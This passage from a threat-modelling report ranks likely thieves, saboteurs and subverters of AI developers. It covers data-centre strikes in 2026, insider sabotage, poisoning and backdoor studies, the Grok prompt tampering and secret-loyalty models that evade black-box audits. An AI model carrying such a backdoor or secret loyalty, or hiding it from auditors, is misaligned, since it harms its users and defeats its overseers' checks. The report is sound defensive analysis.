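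Extortion is the main reason to keep criminals on the list of possible weight thieves. A gang that threatens to publish a stolen model needs no buyer, because it can demand payment from the developer. No leading developer appears to have publicly reported such a demand.

### People who leak for status or principle

Some people steal a model to give it away. They may want admiration from an online community, or believe that powerful models should belong to everyone. An employee who thinks his company is misleading the public would have more use for an internal safety report than for the weights. Lawful whistleblowing may be enough for him if he trusts the channels for it.

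Weights have leaked when many people already had access to them. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights were already spreading beyond its control. Nobody has publicly established who leaked them or why. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

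An image-generation model from NovelAI, a smaller company, appeared online in October 2022 after intruders broke into the company's code repositories. Outsiders can therefore steal weights as well as share weights they were given.

In 2026, the press reported that people had used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organisations. The reports did not confirm that anyone had copied its weights, and as of October 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed.

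### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Clumsy thefts are overrepresented among known cases. Ding stored Google's secrets in an account on Google's own cloud service while he was employed there, and told potential investors that he could copy the company's technology. Even so, about 22 months passed between his first uploads and his indictment. A more careful employee could have memorised the main ideas and kept quiet.

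Suppose ten careless thieves and ten careful ones all succeed. If victims catch half of the careless thieves and one in twenty of the careful ones, the record will contain, on average, five careless thefts and 0.5 careful ones. Anyone who relied on the record would think careless thieves were ten times as common as careful ones, when there were equal numbers of each.

Detection also depends on the method of theft. Distillation is easier to detect than a leak in conversation at a conference, because it leaves logs on the victim's servers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese firms need false accounts or resellers to reach it, and both leave evidence for investigators. A rival elsewhere could open an ordinary account and look like any other customer. Chinese firms may therefore account for a smaller share of the world's distillation than the recorded cases suggest.

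Victims have reasons to keep a theft quiet, since admitting it may alarm investors and show the thief how he was caught. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. OpenAI had told its staff but did not tell the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

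Victims can also have reasons to publicize a theft. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported, and xAI was suing a competitor. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These facts don't make the accusations false, but they do mean that the number of public accusations partly reflects who benefits from making them.

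### A provisional ranking

This ranking estimates how likely each group is to try to steal something from a leading developer, not how much damage it would do.

| Place | Likely thief | Most likely target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival firms | A model's abilities | Repeated accusations by Anthropic, OpenAI and US agencies; China denies them and no court appears to have ruled |
| 2 | Departing employees | Insights | Ding's theft convictions, now under appeal; unproven claims in civil suits |
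| 3 | States | Weights and insights | Strong motive and capability, but no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights |
| 4 | Criminals | Access to models, and data they can sell or ransom | Microsoft's lawsuit and Anthropic's account of resellers |
| 5 | Leakers | Weights or documents that many people already hold | The LLaMA and Mistral leaks |

The top two rankings are based mainly on cases, but the ranking of states third is mostly inference. If the list covered only theft of weights, states would probably rank first, because they can afford to run a large model, have uses for it that they would never need to make public, and don't have to find a buyer. Leakers would rank higher for a developer that shares its weights with many partners, because in both the LLaMA and Mistral cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders before they leaked.

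## Judging who is likely to sabotage

The likely saboteurs differ from the likely thieves, because a thief needs a use or a buyer for what he takes, while a saboteur only needs to break something that somebody else depends on. A burning data centre is also much harder to hide than a copied file. For states at war, at least, the public evidence of sabotage from 2026 is better than any on the theft of weights.

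### Iranian strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. A drone that landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

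Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the US military there, though both direct hits were in the UAE. AWS declined to comment. An American military contractor said that classified government work stays in US-only facilities, but that some contractors' data might have been at the damaged sites. Tehran has since applied the Guards' argument to the whole region. *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, contends that a data centre serving both an economy and an army loses the immunity of a civilian site. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), from Responsible Statecraft, an American critic of the war, also blames Washington for giving the sites a military use.

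AWS groups its data centres into zones with separate power and cooling, and designs each region to survive the loss of one zone. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. Several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in April, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*.

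On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore resources and data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged facilities. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent losses in both countries. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. An attack on availability can therefore destroy information permanently, mainly when customers have no copy outside the region.

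Iran then threatened targets it had not hit. The Guards published a list of American technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and Google. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purporting to show Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA* (2026) reports that in October Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, added undersea cables to the possible targets. On 30 November, CNN released an interview in which he threatened American companies' unfinished data centres in the region if President Trump resumed the war. "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century*.

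Rezaei predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out that he offered no evidence for this, and that the International Energy Agency expects the United States itself to have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030. The threat is still credible on a smaller scale, because Iran has already carried out such strikes. It is also conditional, because Iran is using it to deter the United States. The chance of an attack therefore depends heavily on a decision in Washington, which data centre operators do not control.

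The strikes have already affected plans for a UAE AI campus that they didn't hit. The UAE had planned to put 5 gigawatts of capacity on a single site of 10 square miles. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to six people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters, the government was revising them. The first gigawatt will probably go ahead on the original site with added protection, and the rest will probably be spread around the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or timetables.

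### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Russia attacked several Ukrainian data centres in September 2026, and its Defence Ministry gave a military reason each time. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists Russia's claims that one site processed intelligence, another exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's defence ministry, and a third carried the security services' international communications. The strikes also cut ordinary internet services, and one left 100,000 households briefly offline.

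Ukrainian drones then hit five Russian sites in eleven days, according to *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. They struck three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. On 14 October they hit a site in Balakovo owned by Sberbank, the country's biggest bank and, with Yandex, its leading AI developer, and on 18 October a St Petersburg data centre serving the social network VKontakte. President Zelensky didn't explicitly claim the first strike, but he said that day, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

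The attacks on Yandex disrupted payments, taxi bookings and online orders, and arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Sberbank said its services were running normally.

The effect on AI is less clear. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, says the Yandex sites housed all three of the company's supercomputers, but that as of mid-October neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether the strikes had damaged any supercomputers. *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, reports more serious disruption, citing an investigation by T-invariant. It says all three machines were shut down indefinitely after soot entered the servers through a system that cools them with outside air, and that cleaning them could take up to half a year. Yandex had said only that it was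 assessing the damage at Sasovo and couldn't confirm that the equipment was recoverable.

How much such a loss would matter depends on how far behind Russia already was in AI. Sberbank puts the lag behind the United States and China at up to nine months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin cites an estimate of as much as three to five years, from a Kremlin-aligned university. Sberbank sells AI models, so it has an interest in the smaller figure. Martin expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race. One of Yandex's supercomputers ranked 19th in the world by 2022 but had fallen to 101st by October 2026. The machine was ageing, but sanctions make even its old Nvidia chips hard to replace.

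Retaliation did not stop the Russian strikes. In November, Коммерсантъ's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине* reported an attack on the server rooms of a Ukrainian telecoms company. According to V102.ru's *ВС РФ поразили энергообъекты, цеха БПЛА и сухогруз в Чёрном море*, Russia claimed further hits in early December on data centres in Dnipro and in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv, and its Defence Ministry said it had destroyed the one in Vyshhorod. Russia might have attacked more sites if Ukraine had not retaliated, but public evidence cannot show whether it would have.

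### Employees with access

An employee can disrupt AI development with almost no money. In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu. SHINE's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that, according to an internal memo, he was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources and had tampered with code in June and July, badly disrupting a research project's model training. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* reports that the court found he had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages.

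Tian has since discussed the episode with Bloomberg, and two Chinese-language summaries of the interview differ about his motive. According to one, he shut down another intern's project to free computing power for other researchers. According to the other, am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, he thought other people's projects were less valuable than his own and wanted the computing power for himself. In both accounts he was competing for chips, and neither suggests that he wanted to harm ByteDance.

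According to online rumours, the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the rumours seriously exaggerated and said that only one research project had suffered. A company might well play down such a loss, but ByteDance was also seeking damages, which gave it some reason not to. Tian's AI start-up has since raised $30 million, so the case may not deter other interns much.

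A second Chinese case did more damage. *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) describes what prosecutors call Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. An engineer surnamed Wang had agreed to run an outside acquaintance's model on his employer's machines without permission. His department had moved to other servers, and he had acknowledged the instruction to move his files. About a month later he logged in to the old servers with his old password and deleted another department's files to make room. The command ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff stopped it, and erased 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models the company had developed. Wang received a sentence of five years and ten months, which an appeal court upheld.

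As insiders, both men would count as OC3 on RAND's scale. Monitoring for angry employees might have identified Tian, but probably not Wang, who apparently had no grievance and wanted to do a favour on the side. Cancelling his old password when his department moved might have prevented the episode.

### Why data centres attract attack

Martin says data centres are exposed because they are large, fixed in place and run on systems that depend on one another. The Kaluga campus covers 1.4 million square feet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Operators cannot move a data centre when they expect an attack, as an air force can move its bombers. It is usually above ground, and an attacker can find it months ahead.

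The systems inside a data center multiply the effect of a small explosion. Servers need electricity and cooling, so an attacker can stop them without hitting them. The near miss in Bahrain caused a local power fault that put a whole zone out of action. In the UAE, the sprinklers and hoses that put out fires added water damage. If T-invariant is right, Yandex's cooling system spread soot from a fire and damaged machines that the drones had missed. A drone with a fairly light load of explosives can therefore do lasting harm.

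Guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but don't stop missiles, according to an Associated Press report published by WTOP News, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Spare capacity helps only if the attacker can't reach it as well. AWS keeps the availability zones in a region within 100 kilometres of one another. That is probably far enough apart to stop a fire or local power cut from affecting more than one zone, but it is not far for a military drone. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its data centres, but then lost the use of key facilities at three of them within four days.

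Destroyed equipment is slow to replace, and some victims take longer than others. Amazon can order new equipment on the open market, but Yandex would take longer to recover from the same fire because it has to find sanctioned chips through intermediaries. Russian law also requires companies to keep their data at home, whereas Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied countries, which limited the damage from Russian strikes. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), Eurasia Group analyst Nick Reiners calls Yandex's few sites "an excellent target" because so much of Russian daily life runs through them.

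### What the attackers were after

Someone who attacks a data centre may want to hurt an economy, disrupt military computing or delay AI development. Knowing the aim helps defenders predict the next target. An attacker trying to hurt an economy will look for the sites that banks and shops rely on, while one trying to delay AI will look for the machines used to train models, even if the public has never heard of them.

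| Case | Reason given | What the evidence best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's strikes, March 2026 | US military work in Bahrain | Hurting military computing, though the visible harm was economic |
| Iran's threats, November 2026 | Retaliation if the US resumes the war | Hurting an economy |
| Russia's strikes, from September 2026 | Ukrainian military communications and intelligence | Hurting military computing, on Russia's word |
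| Ukraine's strikes, October 2026 | Response in kind | Hurting an economy, perhaps also delaying AI |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Freeing computing power | None of the three; the delay was a side effect |

Ukraine's strikes are the best evidence of an attempt to delay AI, and Reuters described them as appearing to target Russia's AI ambitions. Sberbank's Balakovo site was due to house the country's biggest supercomputer from 2027. But the Yandex sites also supported taxis, payments and cloud customers, and a social network's data centre would be an odd target if Ukraine's only aim were to delay AI. It was also unclear at first whether the data centre at Sasovo was the intended target, because it stands in the grounds of a sanctioned machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. The strikes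 on Kaluga and Vladimir made it much more likely that Ukraine was targeting the data centres.

None of these cases shows a state attacking mainly to slow a competitor's AI. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would threaten such attacks to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. The 2026 strikes show that states will hit data centres during a war they are already fighting, but they are weaker evidence that a state would start a conflict over a training run.

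### Covert services, criminals and rival firms

A state that wants to delay another country's AI without a war has good reason to hide its part in the attack. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. AI development would offer similar opportunities. Chips fail and software bugs ruin training runs even without sabotage, so engineers may spend weeks looking for an innocent cause. For the same reason, a lack of known cases is weak evidence of how often covert services attempt sabotage.

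A covert service is most likely to act when the target is important to a hostile government, a delay would be valuable, and the consequences of open force would be too severe. A developer with a leading model and military customers meets the first two conditions, while one that runs a customer-service chatbot probably meets neither.

Criminals usually want damage they can reverse for a fee, as in the SamSam ransomware attacks, and a developer in the middle of an expensive training run would be under heavy pressure to pay. Burning down the building would leave them nothing to ransom. They could in principle still profit by betting on a fall in a company's share price before causing it, though the trade would leave records. Yandex's shares fell 3 percent after the Sasovo strike. Criminals who only want free computing power may also delete a victim's data to make room for their own, as Wang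 did for his acquaintance's model.

Rival firms have the least reason to commit sabotage. Suppose five companies compete with a leading developer and one of them secretly wrecks the leader's training run. All five may gain customers from the delay, but only the saboteur risks prosecution. A company that instead hires the leader's engineers or distills its model can keep most of the benefit. Sabotage would make more sense if the market had only two competitors, or in the last weeks before a decisive contract. In the ByteDance case, the rivalry was inside the company, where one project gained directly when another lost chips.

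### When peacetime frequency misleads

As of February 2026, there had been no confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, but almost all of that record came from places and years in which nobody with drones was at war with the host country or its allies. A data centre operator in the UAE who based a risk estimate on that record would have put the risk close to zero.

Analysts should estimate the chance of war separately from the chance of an attack if war comes. Suppose a site has a 0.1 percent chance of a destructive attack in a year of peace and a 30 percent chance in a year of war, and war has a 10 percent chance of breaking out. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1 percent plus 0.1 × 30 percent, or about 3.1 percent. This is about 30 times the peacetime figure, even though war is unlikely. Once war has begun, the peacetime figure is too low by a factor of 300.

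A related error is to treat the risks to backup sites as independent. If two sites each face a 3.1 percent risk, multiplying the figures gives about a 0.1 percent chance of losing both, but the same war threatens both. If each site has a 30 percent chance of being lost once war comes, and nothing else links them, the chance of losing both is about 0.9 percent, nine times higher. An enemy who deliberately targeted the backups would raise it further.

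An operator also can't count on having time to revise the estimate once fighting starts, because Iran's drones reached the AWS sites one day after the war began. The estimate needs to account for wars that the host country doesn't start. Iran attacked the UAE and Bahrain in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes, because they were neighbours that hosted American forces.

The most likely saboteurs of a data centre depend on its distance from a probable war, so the 2026 strikes should not be generalised to every site. Far from any probable war, employees and extortionists are the most likely saboteurs. Covert services may also be a threat, and rival firms are among the least likely. If war comes within range, the enemy state becomes the most likely saboteur, especially for sites that serve an army or a large part of an economy. A threat model needs both rankings, the event that would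 trigger a switch between them, and the work that must be finished before that event, such as copying irreplaceable data to another region.

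## Judging who is likely to subvert models and the people who run them

Unlike a saboteur, a subverter wants the system to keep working, because its owner would usually notice a failure and stop using it. An intelligence service could use a coding assistant that serves a foreign ministry well for months and then, on a cue, gives the service access to the ministry's computers. Criminals could use the same assistant to get into companies they want to extort. Propagandists would like a trusted chatbot to repeat their version of a war. A company's leader, or a faction among its staff, might want a model that quietly favours them over the board, the customers or the government.

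An attacker's options depend on their access. Anyone can put text on the web, where developers collect training data. Only an employee or an intruder can change a model's instructions, and shaping its training in detail probably takes someone senior or several people working together.

### Poisoned training data

An outsider can publish documents written to teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model reads a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1 percent. That would be an impractical amount of text for the largest models.

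Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to plant a harmless behaviour, making the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

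One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, so the result would be alarming if it held for dangerous behaviour. In its summary, Anthropic limits the result to simple backdoors with "low-stakes behaviors". The researchers didn't check whether the gibberish survived post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and the habit slowly weakened with further training on clean text. They also planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, but only through the fine-tuning data. Developers usually write or buy that data privately, so an outsider would first have to get access to it.

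Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled part of the gap. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the web text a model is first trained on, and kept all the later training clean. They then turned models of up to 4 billion parameters into agents that run commands on a user's computer. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7 percent of the prompts that contained the trigger. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so the average rate on a single try could have been as low as about 8 percent. With a different type of trigger, the agent issued the command on only 10.5 percent of prompts.

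In that experiment, 0.1 percent of the data came to about half a million documents. With the weaker trigger, cutting the number to 2,500 reduced success from 20 percent of prompts to 1.4 percent in a single training run. The two studies measured success differently, but claiming in a threat model that 250 documents are enough to create a dangerous backdoor goes well beyond the evidence. Dismissing the risk would be just as wrong, because success rose with model size throughout the range that Hu and colleagues tested, and 1.4 percent may satisfy an attacker who needs one success among thousands of users.

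Training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers planted a behaviour during fine-tuning, and it was switched off by later preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Preference training made almost no difference to Hu and colleagues' agents, possibly because the preference data dealt with harmful requests, as the fine-tuning backdoor did, but contained nothing that contradicted the command planted in the agents. If so, developers can't rely on general safety training to remove a behaviour they haven't thought of.

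States and criminals have the most to gain from an agent that runs their commands. Some people poison data to protest against AI companies. No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider planted a working backdoor in one of its models.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence models through the web. Its roughly 150 websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites only copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Its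 researchers coined the term "LLM grooming" for this, but they claim only a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

Researchers disagree about whether it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate. The researchers, working from Manchester and Bern, gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

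The gap may come largely from the questions. NewsGuard asked about false claims it already knew the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the cases they found to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If only propaganda sites have covered a rumour, a chatbot that searches the web for it will find little else. Lawfare, an American national security publication, also distinguishes such accidental exposure from deliberate grooming. Thirteen prompts is a small sample, and both tests are old by the standards of chatbots.

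A chatbot's answers alone can't show that the network changed a model during training, because the chatbot may be quoting a page it has just found, in which case the operator can exclude the site. The network has published more than 14,000 times as many articles as the 250 documents that produced gibberish, but this is a poor guide to its power, because a false claim about Ukraine has to compete with an enormous amount of ordinary reporting, while an odd trigger phrase has no competition on the web. A threat model should probably rate attempts of this kind as near certain and their effect on well-covered subjects as small.

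### Changed instructions

An operator gives a chatbot standing instructions, known as the system prompt, which the model reads before each conversation. Changing them requires no training and takes effect at once.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and xAI promised more checks.

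*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* points out that the company didn't disclose who had made the change. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and it later published Grok's prompts. Outsiders can check the published prompts for political instructions, but they have to trust that these are the prompts in use.

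The obvious suspect in a case like this is someone with the right access and strong views, but the public evidence doesn't show whether that person acted alone. xAI investigated itself, and its use of the word "unauthorized" shows only that the company disowned the change. Users noticed within hours because the result was absurd. If the instruction had only tilted Grok's answers to questions about South Africa, many users would have taken the tilt for the model's ordinary bias.

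### Compromised suppliers

AI developers rely on software that other people write, and an attacker who tampers with it can reach many companies at once. In May 2026 a hacking group distributed 84 malicious packages tied to TanStack, an open-source software project. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) identifies the group as TeamPCP.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malicious code reached two employees' devices and that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that show users an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates to prevent anyone from passing off a fake app as its own. It found no evidence that the attackers had altered its software or reached its intellectual property.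 After an earlier incident, OpenAI had begun installing controls that would have blocked the malicious package, but the two devices didn't have them yet.

At Mistral (2026), the attack produced tampered versions of the packages that customers use to connect their programs to its models. Each was online for about three hours. Some didn't work, but one could steal credentials from a customer's machine. Mistral found no impact on its own infrastructure.

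Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers wanted to change a model. They collected credentials wherever their code ran, and OpenAI describes the attack as part of a shift from targeting single companies to targeting shared software. The most likely attacker by this route is therefore a criminal group that reaches an AI developer more or less by chance. What the group finds could be worth more to an intelligence service than to the group, so the developer should plan for the possibility that the group will sell it. Both accounts come from the victims, and OpenAI published its findings within days of the attack.

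### Secret loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the people with the best access to AI systems. Anyone seizing power by force has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or inform on him. If AI systems take over their work, he needs only the systems' obedience. The leader of an AI project could have a model trained to serve him secretly while appearing to serve its users. The model would pass its security tests, the army and the ministries would adopt it, and it would act for him once it controlled enough. A model that helps build its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them, so a single act of tampering might last for generations of models. A foreign intelligence service or a faction of engineers could attempt the same thing with similar access.

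Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a modest version of a secret loyalty. They fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when a user already showed such views. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it and almost never in others. Auditors who questioned the models with fixed prompts found nothing until they knew which politician to ask about, and even then no method drew out the loyalty in more than 17 percent of answers. Checking samples of the training data worked better, and found planted examples even when they made up about 3 percent of the data, though with more false alarms.

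There are good objections to the coup argument. A model that encourages users in one narrow situation is very different from one that recognises its master's interests over months, in situations nobody foresaw. A plotter would also worry about the other 30 percent, because a loyalty that misfires could expose him. And training a large model involves many people, any of whom might notice strange data or results.

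In reply to the last objection, Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI may do much of this work itself, which would leave fewer human witnesses. Their argument gets stronger as developers automate their research. Data checks protect better against a rogue engineer than against the head of the company, who may decide who sees the data. No secret loyalty has been publicly confirmed in a deployed model, and at present a leader who wants a model to take his side can change its instructions more easily than he can build in a secret loyalty. A coup by this method is probably unlikely today. Senior leaders usually commission the threat model, which makes it awkward to list them among the possible attackers, but it should still do so.

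### Recruiting, bribing and coercing staff

An attacker who can't reach a training run or a system prompt directly may recruit an employee who can. The employee keeps doing his job, often well, while also working for the attacker. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had accepted a luxury watch and money from a Saudi official and looked up information about accounts that criticised the kingdom. A government that would pay for information from a social network has an obvious reason to recruit someone at a company whose chatbot answers political questions.

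Attackers can also get their own people hired. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, announced that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews and a background check. The company caught him because he began loading malware as soon as his work computer arrived. US prosecutors say a single scheme placed North Korean workers at more than 300 American companies. Most of these workers seem to be after wages for their government, but the government could give them other orders at any time. In 2024 RAND's experts thought only states had much chance of getting their own people hired, but remote work may have made it easier since then, including for criminals.

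An infiltrator doesn't always need to be hired. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux computers rely on. After winning the trust of its overworked maintainer, Jia Tan added a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 while investigating logins that took about half a second too long. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, but many people suspect a state because the operation took so much patience.

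Blackmail works only while the victim has something to hide or somebody to protect. An employee who has accepted one small bribe is easier to coerce afterwards, because he now has to hide the bribe. A state can also threaten an employee's relatives if they live within its reach. A developer can make blackmail less effective by letting staff report an approach, or an early mistake, without losing their jobs. Treating everyone with family abroad as a suspect does the opposite, because it discourages those employees from reporting an approach.

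States have the strongest reasons to recruit people for subversion, since they can wait years for a return and can offer protection as well as money. Criminals mostly want access they can use or sell quickly. Rival firms would usually rather hire staff away.

### Why subversion is the hardest attack to deter

Punishment deters an attacker if he expects somebody to notice the attack and trace it to him while he can still be reached. An attacker who subverts a model has reason to doubt all three. A fire at a data centre is obvious the same night, and a criminal who encrypts a company's files announces it himself, but a subverted model can look like a good one. On standard tests after pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent, so a developer comparing scores would have seen nothing wrong.

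Years can pass between planting a trigger and using it. An attacker might publish a poisoned document in 2026, a developer might collect it in 2027 and train on it in 2028, and nobody might use the trigger until 2029. By then the web host may have deleted its records and the person who ordered the attack may have changed jobs. Investigators would also have to rule out other causes. A slanted answer can come from ordinary bias in the training text, and an agent that runs a malicious command may have picked it up from a web page it had just read.

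Denial has problems too. An outsider who plants documents usually can't tell whether a developer kept them. This uncertainty might deter an intelligence service that needs dependable results, but not someone who can make each attempt with almost no money or effort.

Employees are easier to deter than outsiders if the operator records every change to prompts, data and training code and requires a colleague to approve it. Staff know that a change recorded under their name can be traced to them in a day. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend inspecting commands before they run. The operator doesn't need to know what trigger an attacker has hidden, because the agent still has to issue the command.

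### Reading silence correctly

The public record leaves out careful subverters, just as it leaves out careful thieves. Propagandists and indiscreet employees therefore look like the most likely subverters, because propagandists publish their work openly and the Grok incident was too strange to miss. If a developer finds no subversion, how reassuring that is depends on how good its checks are.

Suppose a developer believes there is a 20 percent chance that somebody has planted a hidden behaviour in its model, and its checks would find one such behaviour in ten. Before the checks run, there is an 18 percent chance that the model has a hidden behaviour they will miss (0.2 × 0.9) and an 80 percent chance that it is clean. If the checks find nothing, the developer should lower its estimate from 20 percent to about 18 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.98). If the checks would have found nine in ten, finding nothing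 would justify an estimate of about 2 percent. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-prompt audits found nothing when run without naming the politician, so a similar audit that finds nothing should barely change the estimate.

Even these figures cover only attacks that succeeded. A filter that discards low-quality web pages may also discard poisoned documents without anyone recognising them as an attack. This protects the model, but the developer does not learn who tried to poison it or how often.

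The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of findings as proof that the attacker is skilled. Anyone who reasons this way will believe in the attack whatever the checks find, and could spend any amount of money responding to it. It is better to measure how well the checks work. One team plants harmless behaviours in test models, and another team looks for them without knowing what they are or which models have them. The share that the second team finds can replace the guess of one in ten, although real attackers may hide their work better than colleagues do.

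## Working out whether an attack pays the attacker

A defender can know who is likely to attack without knowing what would deter them. A longer prison sentence, for example, might deter some thieves but not others. For instrumental attackers, who want what the attack will bring about, a defender can partly work this out by comparing what the attacker expects from the attack with what he could get by other means.

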